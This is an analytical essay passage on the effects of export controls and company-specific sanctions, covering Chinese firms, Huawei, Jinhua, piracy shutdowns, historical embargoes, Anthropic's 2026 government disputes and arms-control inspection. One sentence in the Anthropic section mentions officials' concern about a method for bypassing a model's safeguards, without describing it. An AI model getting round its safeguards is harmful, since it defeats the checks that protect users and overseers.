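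The 89.5 percent estimate is probably too high. By definition, every affected firm had bought controlled goods before 2007 and no comparison firm had. Some affected firms would have stopped buying them even without the rule, and some comparison firms would have started. The controlled goods' share of China's imports from the United States fell after 2007, but not to zero.

The affected firms also did more research. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and other applications by 41.6 percent, so the firms were not just copying what they had lost. The increase began soon after the rule and grew over time.

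Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded even more strongly in percentage terms. Their applications for related patents rose by 361 percent, while their other patenting did not change significantly. But they started from a very low base, with 100 suppliers going from about two related applications a year to about nine. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices. Some of these firms may have won their customers because they had developed a substitute, which would exaggerate the effect.

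When Liu and colleagues matched the two groups of importers more closely, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. The Chinese government had also begun a 15-year plan in 2006 to promote home-grown technology. That plan could explain some of the increase in patents if it favoured the militarily useful products that the Americans chose to control. Still, the two groups' patenting had followed similar paths until 2007, and the increase was clear among private firms, so state companies following orders cannot be the whole explanation.

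### Firms on the Entity List

In the World Bank study, Cao and colleagues found the opposite effect for a different kind of restriction. They identified 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List that held patents, and paired those listed from 2013 onwards with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting records. After listing, a firm's patent applications fell by 9.9 percent. The fall was 14.0 percent when the researchers weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them, a common measure of quality.

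Firms that had worked with American inventors accounted for the entire decline. Firms without such partners patented slightly more after they were listed. American partners had contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the main international routes from 2002 to 2012. Listed firms then worked less with Americans and more with inventors in advanced Asian economies, but the new partnerships did not make up for the loss.

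Some of the harm spread to companies that Washington had not listed. Other Chinese firms in the same technical fields patented less, as did American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors. But Chinese firms in fields that supplied ideas to the restricted ones patented more. Suppliers responded similarly under the China Rule, though the World Bank researchers traced the links between firms through patent citations rather than sales.

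Other studies of the Entity List conflict even on whether firms spend more on research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that research intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the year after listing, while inventions rose little or not at all and may have fallen. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending or intensity between 2015 and 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in both research and patents from 2017 to 2022, mainly among firms that faced stiff competition and high costs.

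| Study | Target | Research effort | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product categories | Spending up 49% | Up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | – | Down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Hu and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | Intensity up 17% | Little change or a fall |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms on the Entity List | No increase | – |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List* | Firms on the Entity List | Up | Up |

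A rise in research intensity may not mean more research. Intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so it goes up when sales fall. A 14 percent fall in sales would raise intensity by about as much as Hu and colleagues found, even if the firm's research spending stayed the same.

Sales seem to have fallen by much more than that. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. They found no significant effect on solvency, and concluded that listing shrinks companies but does not usually put them out of business. All three work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

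Albertson and colleagues' data can't really show whether listed firms survive. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough financial records, and a firm needed three years of accounts after its listing to be included, so a company that collapsed within a year would not appear. Their estimate of the fall in revenue may also be too high, because they could not see whether owners had moved business into new, unlisted companies.

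### Why the results conflict

A product rule and a listing create different incentives. The China Rule deterred sales of a product to many Chinese buyers, so anyone who developed a substitute could sell it to all of them. A listing cuts off one company, which is a much smaller market unless the company is the size of Huawei. A listing also makes foreign partners wary of that company, whereas under the China Rule, American inventors could mostly keep working with Chinese firms that had lost access to American goods.

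The studies also cover different periods. The China Rule study covers years when Chinese patents were increasing in number but not in quality. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, used a language model to judge patents from their abstracts and found that their average importance fell from 2000 to 2010, then rose. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) warns that patent counts reflect government incentives and business strategy as well as invention. The comparison firms had the same incentives, so this should not create a false effect by itself, but many of the extra patents may have been minor. Liu and colleagues did find an increase in patents that examiners later granted, which is some evidence that the ideas were new. Among publicly traded Chinese manufacturers, export controls between 2015 and 2023 led to more patent applications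 of lower quality.

The time since the restriction also matters. The China Rule study follows firms for six years, while many firms on the Entity List had been there for only a year or two when the World Bank's data ended. Data on companies traded in China from 2013 to 2021 suggest that the loss of inventions fades, while the extra research spending continues. If so, some of the studies may disagree because they cover different stages of the same process.

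None of these estimates separates the effect of the American restrictions from that of the Chinese government's response. Hu and colleagues found that subsidies were one reason listed firms did more research, and Hayakawa and Yang found that the state gave more support to the firms under the strictest controls. Policymakers considering a new control should count this response as part of its effect, since Beijing is likely to respond the same way again. But the results would not apply to a country that couldn't afford the subsidies, and these studies do not measure what China gave up to fund them.

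Firms closer to the technological frontier seem to cope better. In the World Bank study, companies with many patents lost less, as did companies in sectors where China was nearly level with the United States. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 39,000 technical fields and found that tension between the two countries had reduced cross-border patenting in only some of them, mostly those that relied on basic science and where China was close behind. Chinese firms may therefore lose the most contact with Americans in the fields where they can best manage without it.

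### Patents and working substitutes

A country can get more patents without replacing what it lost. To get a patent, an inventor has to show that an idea is new and usable, not that a factory can produce it cheaply and reliably. China's prototype lithography machine could generate the right light but could not make a chip. The Soviet Union had complete Western chemical plants to learn from and still failed to build its own.

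There is stronger evidence that cutting firms off makes them try harder to invent than that they succeed. The firms affected by the China Rule don't seem to have replaced everything they lost. Their patenting rose, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. Some of the new research may have helped them manage without the missing parts rather than make them. Liu and colleagues leave open whether that research eventually made the firms more productive.

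Researchers have studied longer-term effects in two episodes outside the current rivalry. They measured spinning capacity in one and exports in the other, so the evidence does not depend on patents alone.

### French cotton under Napoleon

British inventors mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and France fell far behind. By 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, and Britain had about 18,000. Britain tried to keep its lead by law, banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French manufacturers still got hold of blueprints and hired some British engineers, including 12 who built a mill in Toulouse. But Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, argues that the ban kept most French spinners from the know-how that people acquire only by working with the machines.

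From 1806, during his war with Britain, Napoleon tried to ruin British trade by keeping the country's goods, including cotton yarn, out of Europe. His troops closed much of the northern coast, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, so smugglers brought cotton in through Spain and Malta. The price of British yarn therefore rose sharply in northern France but far less in the south. Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from a shipping newspaper and compared regions by how much further British goods had to travel to reach them.

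Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanical spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. Most of the growth was along the English Channel, where protection from British yarn had increased most, while some southern mills went bankrupt. France traded less wool and leather with Britain, and those industries showed no such pattern. The effect outlasted the war. For each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. French cotton exports also grew. Juhász's 2018 version adds that the protected regions had more productive industry per head, but only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

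France caught up in machine spinning when the blockade cut off British yarn. Before then, French machine-spun yarn had cost at least twice as much as British yarn, so few people had a reason to start a mill. The blockade gave French spinners customers, and the spinners already had enough of the technology to supply them. But Britain's ban on exporting machines and on emigration seems to have slowed France down.

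American policy towards China uses both kinds of restriction. The limits on AI chips protect Chinese chip designers from Nvidia, much as the blockade protected French spinners. The limits on chipmaking machines resemble the British ban, and keep the factories that make those designers' chips from meeting demand. On this reading, selling chips while withholding the machines would do the least to build up a Chinese industry, though it would also give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

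The comparison has limits. French spinners needed cheap machines, many turned by hand, and could learn to use them from a few immigrants, whereas a modern chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Juhász said in the AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018) that temporary protection really only helps countries behind the frontier, because they still have existing methods to learn. China is behind in chipmaking, but less so in AI models.

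### Rare earths in 2010

China has also restricted supplies to other countries. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for rare earths by 72 percent for the second half of the year. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, China reportedly halted all rare earth shipments to Japan. At the time, China mined nearly all of the world's supply. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal.

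Manufacturers outside China could not easily replace rare earths with other materials, so they had a strong reason to find ways to use less of them. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) searched patents worldwide for *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* and found that inventions that saved or replaced rare earths surged outside China. Carmakers including Toyota and Tesla announced plans to reduce their use. Outside China, industries that depended heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same countries. This did not happen in China, where the metals were plentiful.

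The gain in exports was small. An industry with one standard deviation more exposure than average grew its exports by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year, or about 3 percent over eight years. But without new inventions, these industries should have shrunk. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, new technology cancelled almost all of the harm to other countries.

The same countries did much less to replace the Chinese supply. New mines took years to open and produced less than planned, and the owner of the main American mine went bankrupt. China lifted its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, which removed much of the urgency. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, foreign manufacturers still depended on Chinese supply.

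Cutting off a rival can therefore lead it to invent a lot without removing the chokepoint. For Chinese AI, the equivalent would be methods that achieve the same capability with fewer chips. These would reduce the harm from the chip controls but wouldn't give China a chip industry that could match TSMC.

### How much American science does China still need?

Invention also depends on published science, and China now produces much more of its own. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, searched 6.7 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases from earlier research papers, then checked which countries those papers came from. In 2000, China accounted for 1 percent of this science and the United States for 32 percent. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 China's share was 26 percent and the United States' share was 17 percent.

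China also introduces more of the ideas that its patents use. Among ideas less than ten years old when a Chinese patent used them, the share that first appeared in a Chinese paper rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 46 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 percent. Of the older ideas, 41 percent still come from the United States and 3 percent from China, but they were published so long ago that no law could withhold them now.

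A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read a particular paper or needed it. Chinese scientists also publish far more than they did in 2000, so Chinese papers would contain a growing share of the phrases even if inventors had not changed what they read. Boeing and colleagues (2025) also find that foreign knowledge has become much less important to Chinese patents, but that the patents have become narrower and less innovative. Reliance on domestic science may reflect both strength and a loss of contact with foreign researchers.

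Export controls can't be the main cause of the rise, because it began long before the Entity List grew rapidly in the late 2010s. But the rise does weaken the case for keeping American research from China. By 2025, Chinese papers had overtaken American ones as a source for Chinese patents in AI and semiconductors, although American papers still had a small lead in high-performance computing. The chip controls, however, mostly withhold equipment rather than research, and Chinese manufacturers still can't make the most advanced lithography machines despite Chinese research on them.

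## What happens when the law strikes at a single company?

Albertson and colleagues estimated that being placed on the Entity List costs a Chinese firm more than half its revenue. That average is a poor guide to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips, which is far bigger than most listed firms. The estimate also leaves out the target's competitors. If they take over its work, a government can ruin the company and barely slow the technology.

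### Why governments single out companies

The American government can act quickly against a single company. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, and it needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department can also send a supplier a private "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, often before it announced public restrictions.

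Criminal cases take much longer. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against companies in the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, one week into the trial. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) calls it the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act.

Evidence of wrongdoing still helps a government justify a listing. In January 2019 American prosecutors charged Huawei with bank fraud and with breaking sanctions on Iran, and the Commerce Department cited the charges when it listed the company in May. Allies that would not embargo a whole industry may accept action against one firm accused of a crime.

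A national champion is also an obvious target and a useful one in negotiations. A week after the listing, Trump said Huawei might be part of a trade deal with China.

### Where the work goes

If the law cripples a company, competitors can take over most of its staff, knowledge, equipment and customers. It therefore helps to separate three effects: what the company loses, how much the total work in its field changes, and whether the technology arrives later or takes a different form.

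Suppose a company with 40 percent of a market closes, and its competitors pick up three quarters of its customers. The market shrinks by only 10 percent (40 percent × ¼). If the competitors' products are just as good, the closure may not set the technology back.

In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese investors that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. About 8,000 staff went with the brand. Honor no longer belonged to a company on the US Entity List, so it could buy American chips again, and by 2022 it was the second-largest phone brand in China.

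### Napster and the sites that followed

Napster, which Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Napster kept a central index of who had which song, though the songs did not pass through its machines. Record companies sued in December 1999. In July 2000, a federal judge ordered Napster to stop the copying. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in February 2001, and the service went offline that July. Napster filed for bankruptcy a year later.

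The shutdown destroyed Napster, but file-sharing recovered within months. The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded 2.79 billion files through Napster in February 2001, its busiest month, and 3.05 billion through four of its successors in August, after the shutdown.

Several of Napster's successors were harder to close because they had no central index. On Gnutella, each computer passed searches on to its neighbours, while Kazaa and Grokster used some customers' computers as temporary indexes. A judge therefore could not stop the searches by ordering one company to switch off its machines. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2005 that companies could be liable for distributing such programs if they encouraged people to infringe copyright. Programmers had released Gnutella in March 2000, before any court ruled against Napster, so the lawsuit did not produce the decentralised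 design, but it gave users a strong reason to switch. The knowledge also spread beyond music when Kazaa's founders created Skype, which carried phone calls over a similar network.

Economists have measured the effects of later shutdowns more carefully. In January 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, a site where people stored and shared files, many of them pirated films. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith reasoned that if the closure helped film studios, digital sales should have risen most in countries where Megaupload had been most popular. They compared 12 countries and estimated that the closure raised two studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks. Smith's research centre received money from the American film industry, which had an interest in that result.

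Cinemas did not benefit in the same way. Christian Peukert, Jörg Claussen and Tobias Kretschmer compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not. Only films that opened in many cinemas earned more after the shutdown, and the average effect was negative. They suggest that smaller films had relied on pirates recommending them to friends.

Police raided and closed kino.to, a popular German site for pirated films, in June 2011, but the effect wore off quickly. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert found from individuals' web browsing records that the site's former users watched 30 percent less pirated video over the following four weeks, while their use of legal services rose by only 2.5 percent. The users then moved to other illegal sites. One site had dominated the German market before the raid, and several shared it afterwards, which would have made another raid less effective.

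Acting against many sites at once seems to work better than acting against one. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, Danaher, Smith and Rahul Telang found no increase in the use of legal services, because people went to other pirate sites. When the providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, use of paid services rose by 7 to 12 percent.

All these studies measure how much people used a technology, not how fast anyone developed it. A viewer can find another website in minutes, while an engineer who loses access to a chip factory may need years to find another. The file-sharing cases are therefore good evidence that customers switch to other services, but they can't show how long a shutdown would delay the development of chips or AI models.

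### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-owned company that planned to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominated the market. Jinhua built what the South China Morning Post describes as a US$6 billion factory and paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the manufacturing process. Some of the UMC engineers on the project had come from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and Micron accused them of bringing its secrets with them.

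The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on October 29, 2018, as the company was preparing for mass production. Engineers from the American firms that supplied its machines left the factory within days, and UMC suspended its work with Jinhua. The Financial Times reported in January 2019 that Jinhua would have to stop production by March because it was running out of materials.

That same autumn, prosecutors charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in February 2024, more than five years after the listing, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024). The judge found that prosecutors had not proved Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. By then the Justice Department had disbanded the China Initiative, the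 programme that brought the case, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

The acquittal did not take Jinhua off the list. The Commerce Department had justified the listing mainly by arguing that Jinhua's output could threaten the survival of American companies that supplied memory for military systems. That argument did not depend on proof of theft. By the time of the acquittal, Jinhua had already lost the five years in which it had hoped to enter the market.

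In September 2019, less than a year after Jinhua's listing, another Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), began mass-producing DRAM with backing from the city of Hefei. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with about 4 percent of sales. The listing stopped Jinhua almost completely but did not keep China out of the industry. It may still have slowed China's progress in memory, because two competitors might have added capacity faster than one. It had no obvious effect on DRAM elsewhere, since Jinhua had been trying to catch up using methods that other companies already used.

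### Huawei

Huawei's listing in May 2019 did limited damage at first, and the company's revenue grew by 19 percent that year. Google stopped supplying its app store and other services for new Huawei phones, which made the phones hard to sell outside China. But the rules did not cover most foreign-made goods if American parts and technology made up less than 25 percent of their value, so TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips.

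In May 2020 the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so TSMC needed a licence to make chips Huawei had designed. In August the department extended the rule to chips Huawei might buy from other designers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September, and Huawei then depended on the chips it had stockpiled. The table gives the figures from Huawei's annual reports, in billions of yuan.

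| Year | Revenue | Phones and other consumer devices | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 215 | 161 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 | 180 | 21% |
| 2025 | 881 | 345 | 192 | 22% |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and its consumer revenue halved. It shipped 240 million phones in 2019 but only about 35 million in 2021. The sale of Honor explains part of this fall, though Huawei would probably not have sold the brand without the American rules. Research spending hardly changed in 2021, but it rose from 16 to 22 percent of revenue because revenue fell. Research intensity can mislead in the same way in studies of listed firms.

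Huawei did not cut research spending when its sales collapsed, and it increased that spending every year afterwards. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. American officials had not expected this so soon. But TSMC had made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones in 2018 and 5-nanometre ones in 2020, so Huawei was back at the level it had reached five years earlier and still behind its 2020 level.

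Huawei also replaced Google's software with its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which it introduced in 2019. New versions since 2024 have not run Android apps. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices used these versions, and Huawei's store offered over 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). That is enough for a working alternative in China, but Android runs on billions of devices.

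By 2025 Huawei was again the top seller of smartphones in China (eNCA, *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped 17.3 percent more phones there than a year earlier (Baburajan, *China Smartphone Market Q3 2026*, 2026), even though the overall market shrank (TechNode, *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter*, 2026).

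Huawei's recovery has been slow and is still incomplete. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reports that revenue in 2025 remained below the 2020 record and that the company still suffers from losing advanced chips and Android. If Huawei had grown by a modest 5 percent a year after 2020, its 2025 revenue would have been about 1,138 billion yuan. Its actual revenue was 23 percent lower.

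After the American rules weakened the Chinese phone company, its competitors picked up many of its customers. According to the market research firm IDC, Xiaomi, which is also Chinese, increased its annual phone shipments by half between 2019 and 2021, from 126 million to 191 million. Apple's rose from 191 million to 236 million.

The AI field had no such replacement. Huawei released its first Ascend AI chip for training models in August 2019, three months after the listing. By November 2026 the company had become central to China's AI effort, according to a New York Times account that Parekh summarises. Nvidia had just announced that it would stop selling to China altogether, and Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips. Huawei plans to sell its next generation,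 the Ascend 960, from 2027 and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

The action against Huawei only partly explains this position. Washington made Huawei a worse chipmaker in 2020, but from 2022 its limits on which chips Nvidia could sell in China also shielded Huawei from its strongest competitor. Huawei's growth has also been expensive. Its profit fell by 36 percent in the first half of 2026, and Telecompaper's *Huawei profits fall in H1 on revenues up 10%* (2026) gives higher research spending as one of the reasons.

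### Why Jinhua stopped and Huawei recovered

One explanation is that Jinhua depended on suppliers it could not replace. Another is that the Chinese state rescued Huawei. Two companies are too few to decide between these explanations, so it helps to look at two more companies.

ZTE, a telecoms company with a state-linked controlling shareholder, admitted breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE because the company had lied about punishing the staff responsible. In December 2022 the department added YMTC, a state-backed maker of the flash memory that stores data in phones and computers, to the Entity List.

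| Company | State backing | Suppliers lost | Product on sale at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | Yes | American chip and software companies | Yes, but full of American chips | Main operations stopped within a month; ZTE reopened after a settlement |
| Fujian Jinhua | State-owned | American machine makers and UMC | No | Production stopped within months |
| Huawei | Yes, amount disputed | TSMC and Google | Yes, in several businesses | Revenue fell by 29 percent, then nearly recovered by 2025 |
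| YMTC | Yes | American machine makers | Yes | Factory kept running |

State support can't be a sufficient explanation, because Jinhua was state-owned and ZTE had state backing, yet neither could keep operating without American goods. ZTE reopened only because Trump agreed to a settlement, under which the company paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

Huawei, YMTC and Jinhua all lost important suppliers. The difference seems to be whether a company could survive until it found a substitute. Huawei had stockpiled chips, and its network business, which needed fewer of the most advanced ones, still brought in more than 280 billion yuan in 2021. YMTC had a working factory and customers. Jinhua had no sales, and the company that was selling it a manufacturing process had just withdrawn.

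Huawei could also turn to SMIC, which was years behind TSMC but already owned machines that could make 7-nanometre chips slowly and at high cost. Washington listed SMIC in December 2020 but continued to license many sales of equipment for its older production lines. The Commerce Department also approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, though not all of these led to sales. The embargo on Huawei was therefore less complete than the cutoff that stopped Jinhua.

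State money probably mattered more in the later stages, when Huawei and its partners were building new factories. The American chip industry's trade association, whose members compete with Chinese chipmakers, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state funding for chip production. Huawei itself spent 841 billion yuan, or roughly $120 billion, on research from 2021 to 2025. Even if the association was right, Huawei's sales paid for far more of its recovery than the subsidy did. The state may have decided against a similar rescue of Jinhua once CXMT looked more promising, in which case its choice of which company to support mattered as much as its money.

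### Anthropic

The US government has also used the law against a leading American AI developer, though not to slow it down. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the military on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26.

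The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) observed in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In March the Pentagon made the designation formal and gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

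The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) explains. The courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently barred the government from enforcing its measures against Anthropic and held that they unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

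On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling for Anthropic, made under a different statute, stayed in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

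On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department separately sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to models and access to them unprecedented.

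Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

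Anthropic could obey so quickly because customers reached the models through machines it controlled, much as Napster's users depended on its index. The government could not recall an open-weight model this way.

None of this visibly stopped the company from growing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion for the third, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but the models were available again throughout the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter sales growth, and Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss.

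The June order lasted 18 days of a 91-day quarter. Even if the two models had earned half of Anthropic's revenue and none of their users had switched to its other models, the company would have lost about a tenth of that quarter's sales (½ × 18/91). A loss of that size is easy to miss when revenue is more than doubling. Sales might have grown faster without the disputes. Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of them, in a prospectus quoted by Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

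Anthropic's research also seems to have continued quickly. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites the company's figures that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models wrote 80 percent of its code. Code volume is a crude measure of research. But the designation, by then several months old, affected what the Pentagon could buy and did not take away Anthropic's chips, staff or private customers.

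The June order could have done much more harm if it had lasted longer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research". An order that keeps foreign employees from using the models therefore takes away a research tool as well as a product.

Other companies were also affected to some extent. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers in June after a government request. The technology industry group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves government contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk. These actions may have made developers more cautious about what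 they release or what terms they demand from the military. There is no sign that they delayed the development of AI, which was not the government's aim.

### When a delay is worth having

Supporters of targeting single companies can accept that the companies recover and still think the policy worthwhile. In 2020 Huawei could order chips from the same TSMC production lines as Apple and Nvidia. If it had kept that access, its AI chips might now be close to Nvidia's instead of about four years behind. The 2020 rule ended that access two years before Washington restricted AI chips in general, at a time when few people expected AI to become so important so soon.

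Huawei's importance also made the delay harder for other Chinese firms to undo. Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Biren could still use TSMC until the broader controls of 2022, yet none of them overtook Huawei in AI chips. Xiaomi could replace Huawei in phones because it bought its processors from companies such as Qualcomm, but Huawei held much of China's experience in designing the most advanced chips. Restricting one company comes much closer to holding back a whole field when that company has so much of the field's knowledge.

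Jinhua is a weaker example for this defence, because CXMT entered the same market soon afterwards. But stopping Jinhua cost the United States little, since American machine makers lost only one customer. Slowing Huawei cost far more, because it had been buying about $11 billion a year from American suppliers before its listing.

Targeting a company also warns it and its government. Huawei had more than a year between its listing and the loss of TSMC, and used part of that time to stockpile supplies. A government that wants the longest delay would close every important supply route at once, as happened to Jinhua almost by accident. That would make it harder to offer the target a deal and leave officials less time to discover that they had picked the wrong company.

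## Can rivals in a race bind each other by treaty?

The US government put Huawei on its Entity List without China's consent, but a treaty to limit AI would need that consent, and the United States would have to accept limits too. Rivals often have good reason to make such a deal, because an arms race can cost both of them a fortune and leave neither further ahead, but they seldom reach one. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and arms control agreements covered very little of it.

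### Why inspection is so difficult

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where the army is weak or which buildings to bomb. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat. In their view this is incomplete, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes the country to attack.

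Their mathematical model shows how much inspection a deal needs. Suppose a country has promised not to build a weapon but could start building one in secret in any given month. Leaving out a small adjustment for the passage of time, it will keep its promise if

*(p + d × (1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds that month, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the value of the deal, which the country loses if the other side finds out. *G* is what the weapon would be worth compared with being caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of trying.

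With invented values of 20 for *R*, 100 for *G* and 2 for *c*, inspectors need a 33 percent chance of detecting an effort that has a 10 percent chance of success each month. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need an 88 percent chance of detecting it. If the country can safely tolerate only enough inspection to give a 60 percent chance of detection, a deal is possible for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. If inspection revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

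Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq, even though he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. The security office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war, but this may be too optimistic, since some officials in Washington wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

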